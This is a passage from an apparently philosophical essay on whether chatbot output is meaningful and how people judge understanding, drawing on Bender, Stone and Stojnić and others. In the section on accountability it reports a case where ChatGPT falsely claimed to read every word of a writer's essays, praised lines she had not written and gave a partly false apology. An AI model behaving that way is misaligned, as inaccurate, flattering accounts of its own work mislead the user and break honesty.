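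The example is less helpful to Perez Leon's account of understanding. Our reason for saying that the nurse misunderstood is that the doctor intended something else. If understanding only meant finding the best interpretation of the words, she would have understood. A best guess also has to be about something, and in conversation it is usually about what the other person meant. Perez Leon adds that people can communicate about unreal worlds, but Bender and Koller had already allowed for that.

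So intent doesn't seem necessary for a sentence to be meaningful, but it matters to whether a listener has understood a speaker. This leaves the 2020 definition largely intact but weakens the 2021 claim that a reader who finds meaning in synthetic text is under an illusion.

### Who supplies the meaning?

When a computer seems to speak our language, Bender says, "we're actually the ones doing all of the work". She cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers gave the shapes personalities and told stories about them, so we should expect people to do the same with a computer that produces sentences.

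The philosophy paper *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* holds that readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by naming the bat, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant and false. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction, and that people can still gain knowledge from it.

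If readers are this generous, the fact that a text makes sense to them is poor evidence that anyone meant it. Suppose readers can make sense of 99 percent of texts that somebody meant and 95 percent of fluent texts that nobody meant (the numbers are invented). A reader who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then finds that a text makes sense, should raise the probability that somebody meant it only to

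0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

But readers can't supply everything. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Stone and Stojnić quote, asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two awkward dates. It listed almost a dozen, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. Klein could interpret the names as names of camps, but he couldn't have supplied them, because he didn't know them. Bender could say that the information came from the people who run the camps. That may be true, but then not everything came from the reader. Her point discredits fluency as evidence of understanding, but it does much less to discredit evidence from correct answers that the reader didn't already know.

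### How do we know that people mean anything?

We also interpret other people by imagining minds behind their words. If this habit makes chatbots seem to understand when they don't, it might seem to undermine our reasons for thinking that other people understand. Stone and Stojnić warn that someone who follows Bender and her co-authors' reasoning too far could conclude that all meaning, including that of human speakers, exists only in the audience's interpretation. Unlike the first overgeneralisation, which concerned learning, this one would concern evidence of understanding.

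The conclusion follows only if words are our only evidence, and with people we always have other evidence. We know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and each of us knows from our own case that such a creature can mean what it says. A stranger's letter used to be excellent evidence of a mind because hardly anything except a person could write one. An anonymous message is weaker evidence now that other things can produce one, but we have learned nothing about people that casts doubt on their understanding.

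We also share surroundings with people. If a friend says "Not that one, the other one" while looking at a shelf, we can see what she is looking at, hand her a jar and find out whether we chose correctly. Many such checks have confirmed our interpretations of other people, and most involved much more than text.

People are also accountable for what they say. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, about which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT's output included a claim to be reading every word and praise for lines she hadn't written. When she objected, it produced an apology and another explanation, which was also partly false. A friend who did this would risk losing Guinzburg's trust, and would probably care. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) say that nobody is accountable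 for such text.

Someone can sometimes be held accountable for what a chatbot says. Bender herself cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to honour a bereavement fare policy that its chatbot had described to a customer. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) suggest that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* doubts that such substitutes fully solve the problem, because a commitment in speech holds between the particular people who are talking. Accountability is useful evidence that a speaker means what she says, but being accountable for a sentence isn't the same as meaning it. Air Canada was accountable for a sentence it hadn't meant, and a two-year-old means things nobody would hold her accountable for.

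These differences prevent the second overgeneralisation, but they don't show that chatbots lack minds. An intelligent alien might have a completely different biology and still mean what it said. However, a system trained on human writing will probably produce sentences about its wants and beliefs whether or not it has any. Experiments on its internal activity, or on how it pursues a goal when circumstances change, are better evidence than its statements about itself.

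### What the criterion implies for each case

The sighted child meets both halves of the criterion, and begins to do so before she can speak. The adult blind from birth also meets both, even when she talks about colour. When she asks a shop assistant whether a coat is red, she wants to know, and she understands that the assistant is trying to tell her. The criterion explains her competence with colour words better than a requirement of sensory contact does.

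The image classifier does not take part in communication. A vision-language model can use a picture to work out what somebody means by "the one on the left", so it has a small part of the shared surroundings that people rely on. Otherwise, it is in much the same position as a text-only model.

A text-only model that has only been pretrained probably doesn't mean anything by its output, since nothing in its training rewarded it for getting a message across. Further training to achieve things through conversation would strengthen the case for intent, though it would still be disputed. Interpretation is a separate ability, and Kwon's results suggest that even pretraining can teach a model something about what people are trying to do when they write. If understanding requires both abilities, the criterion separates people from the text-only model fairly clearly. But the eavesdropper understands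 a conversation without taking part in it, and if interpretation is enough, the difference between people and the model may be one of degree.
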